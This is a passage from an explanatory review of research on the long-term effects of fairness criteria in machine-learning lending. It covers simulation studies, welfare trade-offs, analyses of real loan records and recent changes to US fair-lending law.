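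Palit and colleagues gave the lender, a reinforcement-learning program, several objectives. Some rewarded only profit. Others also included either the groups' true positive rates or their average wealth. For each of these measures, the objective could be to raise the sum across groups, raise the figure for the worse-off group, or shrink the gap between groups. The results below are for a learner that accounts for how applicants respond to its policy.

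| Objective besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Smaller gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Smaller gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The equal-opportunity lender in the second row behaved almost like one that maximised only profit. It equalised the groups' true positive rates early, and after that the penalty for inequality no longer affected its decisions. But men applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person. Under the three objectives based on true positive rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. The share of women receiving a loan in a given period peaked early and then declined, while the share of men receiving one kept rising.

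When the lender was trained to shrink the wealth gap directly, it nearly closed the gap but gave up about a third of the maximum profit. The lost profit is more informative than the smaller gap, since the lender was trained to shrink the gap. Focusing on wealth was not enough by itself. When the lender instead tried to raise the wealth of the worse-off group, women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's and the final gap was 3,082, far larger than under profit maximisation.

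Palit and colleagues wrote that equal opportunity reproduces the delayed impact of fairness that Liu and colleagues described in 2018, but the mechanism is different. In Eutopia, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so no loan can make anyone poorer and the over-lending in Liu and colleagues' paper can't occur. Women fall behind because they apply less often. Even a lender that approved nearly everyone left a wealth gap of more than 3,000, whereas approving nearly everyone narrowed the credit gap in Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' run.

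People may also leave because they think a lender is unfair. In the workshop paper *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues connected each simulated applicant to ten neighbours, eight of them from the same group. Applicants who would have repaid left after two refusals in a row. They left after one if the lender had refused a larger share of their neighbours from their own group than of those from the other group. Applicants who were refused and would have defaulted also left.

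With no fairness constraint, the disadvantaged group left much faster. After the first round of departures, the shares of the two groups that remained differed by 27 percentage points, compared with 4 under equal opportunity and 9 under demographic parity. The departures also made the unconstrained lender look fairer than it was, since many of the people it had treated worst were no longer in the data. This survivorship bias could also mislead a real lender that audits only its current applicants.

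Both criteria still scored worse than no constraint on the study's measure of long-term unfairness, where zero is perfectly fair. After five rounds, the score was 0.24 with no constraint, 0.33 under equal opportunity and 0.61 under demographic parity. A rule that required a person's future chance of approval not to depend on their group scored 0.05. However, the simulation adds 1.0 to the features of the advantaged group in every round and only 0.2 to those of the disadvantaged group, whatever the bank decides. Much of the long-term divergence may therefore come from this assumption rather than the lending rules. Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to vary the network and use real data.

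### Which assumptions matter

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) dealt with uncertain assumptions by varying them systematically. It ran a lending model in 768 configurations, which differed in the lender's objective, the lender's loss on a default, the size of the score changes and how the population shifted. It repeated each configuration with different random draws and used a regression to work out which choices had the most effect.

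The lender's objective explained about 76% of the variation in long-term unfairness, and profit maximisation was fairer than equal opportunity. The lender's loss on a default and its interaction with the objective together explained another 17%. The size of the score drop after a default explained just over 1% by itself.

This doesn't show that profit maximisation is generally fairer. She and her colleagues measured how far the gap in approval rates rose above its starting level. Equal opportunity doesn't aim for equal approval rates, and a lender that starts with a large gap can do well on this measure as long as the gap doesn't grow. The percentages also depend on the range of values tried for each assumption.

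The method is more useful for showing what a developer should investigate. In a simulation of predictive policing by She and colleagues, the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation, more than any other factor. A police department can't choose that share, so it would have to estimate it before trusting any forecast of the system's fairness.

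A small change in a setting can overturn a result. In D'Amour and colleagues' attention setting, a simple policy that sent each unit of attention to the site where an incident seemed most likely found the most incidents and was the fairest. Yu and colleagues gave the agent six units of attention and raised the number of sites from five to ten, so the agent could no longer cover every site. Under the simple policy, the average incident rate then rose out of control.

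In the software's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, ML-fairness-gym's developers recommended using simulations, alongside real data and field tests, to find patterns that researchers might then look for in the real world. Their page on the simulated settings, *Environments*, warns that good performance in them is not enough to certify a system for real use. The developers also ruled out leaderboards, because different ideas of fairness are hard to compare.

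Researchers have nevertheless made the software a standard test for new algorithms. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call it the only well-established benchmark in the area, and they rank 11 lenders on profit, credit gap and true positive rates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a similar lending model and cites D'Amour and colleagues and the delayed-impact paper for the claim that static solutions fail to achieve long-term fairness. This claim is too strong as a general rule, because equal opportunity narrowed the credit gap in one run of the model and widened it in another.

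These simulations show that a fairness rule can backfire through several mechanisms, and comparing the simulations reveals which assumptions each mechanism needs. They can't establish how large the effect is in a real credit market, because that depends on quantities researchers can only get from records of real borrowers, such as how much a default harms a borrower and how many people stop applying after a refusal.

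## Debates and data on whether deployed systems help the people they affect

Some researchers have studied whether fairness rules help real people by arguing about what the rules leave out, and others by examining lenders' records. Only part of this research draws on the delayed-impact paper.

### Critiques of fairness criteria

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) cites "Delayed Impact" in support of what it calls the consequentialist critique, which holds that a procedure that looks fair can still produce poor outcomes for a disadvantaged group, so anyone concerned with justice should study outcomes directly.

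Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, made a related argument about immediate effects. They measured a group's welfare by how many of its members receive a favourable decision, and studied a support vector machine, a common type of classifier that draws a boundary between the people to accept and the people to reject. A designer can limit how differently the classifier treats two groups, and a stricter limit moves the boundary. Sometimes this changes no decisions but makes the classifier fit the data less well. At other settings, someone loses a favourable decision and nobody gains one. Hu and Chen proved that a stricter limit can therefore leave both groups and the institution worse off.

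Researchers sometimes cite the two papers together, but the papers define harm differently. Hu and Chen treat every favourable decision as a gain, so by their measure a loan to the sixth applicant in the earlier example would help group A. In Liu and colleagues' model, that loan pushes the group's average below where it started. Hu and Chen don't discuss the delayed-impact paper in their account of related research, and their proof doesn't rely on it.

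Zhang and Hosoi describe a "sociotechnical critique", according to which a narrow focus on the algorithm can hide the unjust social systems around it. This objection also applies to the delayed-impact paper. Its 2018 model starts with two unequal score distributions and leaves out how they arose. The damage from a default is fixed, and only who gets a loan can change. The model also leaves out who decided that the bank should maximise profit. A regulator who relied on it might keep adjusting thresholds when gentler penalties for late payment would do more good.

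Zhang and Hosoi turned this objection into a model of mortgage lending, which they say the 2018 model and Williams and Kolter's inspired. Each person has a probability π of repaying. People who are refused keep the same π, while borrowers gain k if they pay on time and lose ck if they pay late. A borrower's expected change is

k[π − c(1 − π)]

which is positive if π is above c/(1 + c). The score changes in the 2018 simulation correspond to c = 2, so the chance of repayment has to be above two-thirds. If c falls to 1, a chance above one-half is enough.

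Suppose that, in the six-applicant example, a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 75 points instead of 150, and the bank's profits and losses stay the same. Lending to all six applicants then raises the group's mean score by 15 points instead of lowering it by 15. The largest possible gain also rises, from 15 points with three loans to 25 with four.

Zhang and Hosoi also assumed that the lender must use the same threshold for everyone, in line with US law. They proved that if the advantaged group has higher repayment chances throughout the range above the threshold, and nobody's chance reaches 0 or 1, its average improves by at least as much as the other group's, so no threshold can narrow the gap in that round. Changing c can still help, either for everyone or for the disadvantaged group alone. They found that even a policymaker who cares more about efficiency than equality should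 sometimes change it only for the disadvantaged group.

Liu and colleagues' framework can accommodate part of this objection, because it evaluates any fairness criterion using an outcome model, Δ(x), that has to come from knowledge of the particular setting. A gentler penalty would change Δ(x), so the framework can represent this remedy even though Liu and colleagues held Δ(x) fixed. It helps much less with questions of power, because someone has to decide whose welfare counts before the calculation can begin.

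### Putting a weight on welfare

Rolf and all four of her 2018 co-authors returned to this problem in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), with Daniel Björkegren and Joshua Blumenstock as new collaborators. The paper cites the 2018 findings as part of its motivation. It goes beyond the earlier paper's brief proposal to maximise a group's outcome directly by developing a general method for trading off profit against welfare.

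Each person has a profit score p, the institution's expected gain from selecting them, and a welfare score w, the expected change in welfare. The policymaker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and selects everyone for whom

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

Suppose a bank gives welfare a weight of α and profit a weight of 1 − α, and a loan would lose it 1 unit of profit but add 2 units of welfare. At α = 0.2 the weighted total is −0.4, so the bank refuses the loan. At α = 0.5 the total is 0.5, so it lends. As α rises from zero, the bank gives up more profit for welfare, and each additional unit of profit it gives up adds less welfare than the one before.

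In practice, the institution has to predict both scores. Rolf and colleagues proved that prediction errors lower the weighted total by at most (1 − α) times the average error in the profit score plus α times the average error in the welfare score. Welfare is often harder to measure than profit, so a policymaker who gives it more weight also relies more on the less accurate prediction. An accurate profit score can partly make up for poor welfare predictions if the people who bring in more profit also tend to benefit more.

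They tested the method on measurements of abalone, a shellfish that is more sustainable to harvest when it is older. Profit depended on meat and shell, and welfare on age. With 33 training examples, 1% of the full set, the method gave a useful trade-off between profit and welfare. With 16, its welfare predictions were so poor that giving any weight to welfare reduced welfare. A lender that used a bad outcome model to try to help borrowers could harm them in the same way.

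The second dataset covered 39,817 YouTube videos. The researchers based profit on view counts and quality on another team's estimate of the chance that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Compared with the policy that maximised engagement, a policy with 0.1% less engagement had 1.1% higher average quality. At α = 0.8, where the policy already favoured quality heavily, raising quality by a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%.

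YouTube did not change its recommendations and nobody measured the effect on viewers, so the favourable trade-off suggested by the first of these figures is untested in practice. The quality score covers only conspiracy theories, so a video could be worthless in other ways and still score well. Rolf and colleagues checked the curve against 541 hand-labelled videos, but acknowledged that this check was probably optimistic because the quality score had been trained on the same videos.

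Rolf and colleagues contribute most to the debate about fairness criteria by showing that a lender that maximises profit under demographic parity acts as if selecting people from the disadvantaged group had positive welfare value and selecting people from the advantaged group had negative value. A stricter parity rule gives these values more weight. A fairness criterion therefore contains a judgment about welfare that nobody has checked against what a loan does for the borrower. They make this judgment explicit, but concede that their approach shifts much of the difficulty to defining and predicting welfare.

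### What lending records show

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" begins with the observation that profit-maximising loans can harm borrowers, citing 2009 research by Skiba and Tobacman. Its guarantee that profit maximisation does no active harm rests on the assumption that lenders make no such loans. Data are needed to determine whether real lenders satisfy this assumption and whether they misjudge some groups.

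Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online lender made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The lender did not record race, so it estimated each borrower's race from their surname and location. The researchers used a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, and a group whose loans earn less is getting favourable terms.

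Loans to Black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The lender was aiming for slightly higher returns from Black borrowers than from white ones, so the racial gap does not seem to come from accepting lower returns on safer loans. Black borrowers also did not seem to be better at shopping around, because the gap remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every applicant had accepted the first offer.

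The most likely explanation is that the lender underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default. The lender did not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, and that model underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The lender's prices also suggest this error, because Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate.

Overrating borrowers is the reverse of the error that Liu and colleagues considered, and it limits how much a fairness criterion can help. Coots and colleagues studied a single lender, but they cite similar errors in consumer credit scores for Black borrowers and in business credit scores for minority owners. Anyone who defends a fairness criterion as a way to correct underrating should therefore check whether the scores underrate or overrate borrowers.

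The study doesn't show whether the favourable treatment helped. A borrower who repays clearly gains from a lower interest rate, but one who defaults may have been harmed by the approval itself. The records track payments on each loan but not borrowers' later credit scores or finances, so they can't be used to draw an outcome curve.

Scores can also be less informative for one group without being too high or too low on average. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) found this for people in neighbourhoods where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding area's. They used anonymised US credit records from 2000 to 2021 to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on an account within two years. With a single threshold that maximised simulated profit, 85% of creditworthy people in these neighbourhoods would get a loan, compared with 91% in other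 neighbourhoods.

They closed this gap by lowering the threshold only for the poorer neighbourhoods. This reduced their profit measure by about 0.6%, assuming that a default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns. Among people in the poorer neighbourhoods, the share who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who would get a loan and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

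These shares imply that about 84% of the newly approved borrowers would repay. At a four-to-one ratio of loss to profit, that rate would give the lender a small gain instead of the 0.6% loss, so one of the numbers may be off. But a loss that small suggests that the true rate is not far below the break-even point of 80%. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, any repayment rate above two-thirds would raise the group's average score. On these figures, equal opportunity would help the group, as it did in the 2018 simulation at the same ratio.

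Meursault and colleagues shared the main concern of "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", since they counted people who receive loans and default as harmed by the policy. Their main text doesn't cite that paper, though, and they took their method from an earlier paper on equal opportunity that Moritz Hardt co-wrote. No lender used their thresholds. Like Liu and colleagues, they assumed that people would handle a new loan as they had handled their existing accounts.

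They also found that a more advanced prediction model with separate thresholds was both fairer and more profitable than a simpler model with a single threshold. A lender could therefore offset the cost of the fairness rule by upgrading its model at the same time, although it would earn slightly more by upgrading alone.

### What US law allows

A US bank that set a lower threshold for Black applicants, as a fairness criterion might require, would generally break the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all lending, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing. Both forbid disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, even when the aim is to help. Courts have also read both laws as forbidding disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice has unequal effects and no legitimate business reason.

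The two prohibitions can conflict. Coots and colleagues could correct the risk estimates in their study by adding race and gender to the model, but a lender that did so would commit disparate treatment. The researchers estimated that the correction would also lower Black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

Static comparisons between groups shape real lending. Coots and colleagues report that auditors most often compare groups' approval rates or interest rates, which is close to a check for demographic parity. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending laws described a dedicated fair-lending team, though testing methods varied widely. These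 teams look for unjustified gaps, whereas the bank in Liu and colleagues' 2018 model must eliminate the gap whatever its cause. The over-lending they warned about is therefore less likely under current practice than under such a rule.

The main legal route to group-specific thresholds was the special purpose credit program, an exception in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 for lending that meets special social needs. Meursault and colleagues suggested trying the thresholds in these programs. In 2022, federal agencies were encouraging lenders to set up such programs, and lenders could make race a condition of eligibility.

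In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the 1974 act, published a rule that sharply limits that route. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. It also removes disparate impact from the agency's reading of the act. The rule still treats a neutral criterion as discrimination if a lender deliberately uses it as a stand-in for a protected trait, so even thresholds based on neighbourhood income could be risky if a lender adopted them to help a racial group.

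In June, the CFPB also withdrew its earlier advisory opinion on the programs (Lee 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). In August, seven agencies rescinded the 2022 guidance (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had closed their programs by then (Place 2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*).

The courts may not agree with the new rule, whose effective date was 21 July. Black and colleagues note that the rule doesn't settle whether the act itself forbids disparate impact, and that courts have consistently held that it does. The CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, although in 2015 the Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers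 sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### The missing field test

Nobody appears to have tested the delayed-impact paper's central prediction in actual lending. Coots and colleagues used records of real loans, but the lender wasn't following a fairness criterion. Meursault and colleagues applied a criterion, but not to actual lending decisions. A direct test would compare applicants under a fairness rule with similar applicants under the lender's usual policy and follow both groups' credit scores for several years. A US lender could hardly run that test now if the rule required separate thresholds by race.

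A lender could still estimate the most important unknown, Δ(x), without treating racial groups differently. It could approve a random share of the applicants just below its usual threshold and later compare their scores with those of similar applicants it refused. This would estimate Δ(x) near the threshold, where a fairness rule would first change who gets a loan. To find where further lending starts to do harm, the lender might have to approve some applicants well below the threshold, and some of them would probably end up worse off.
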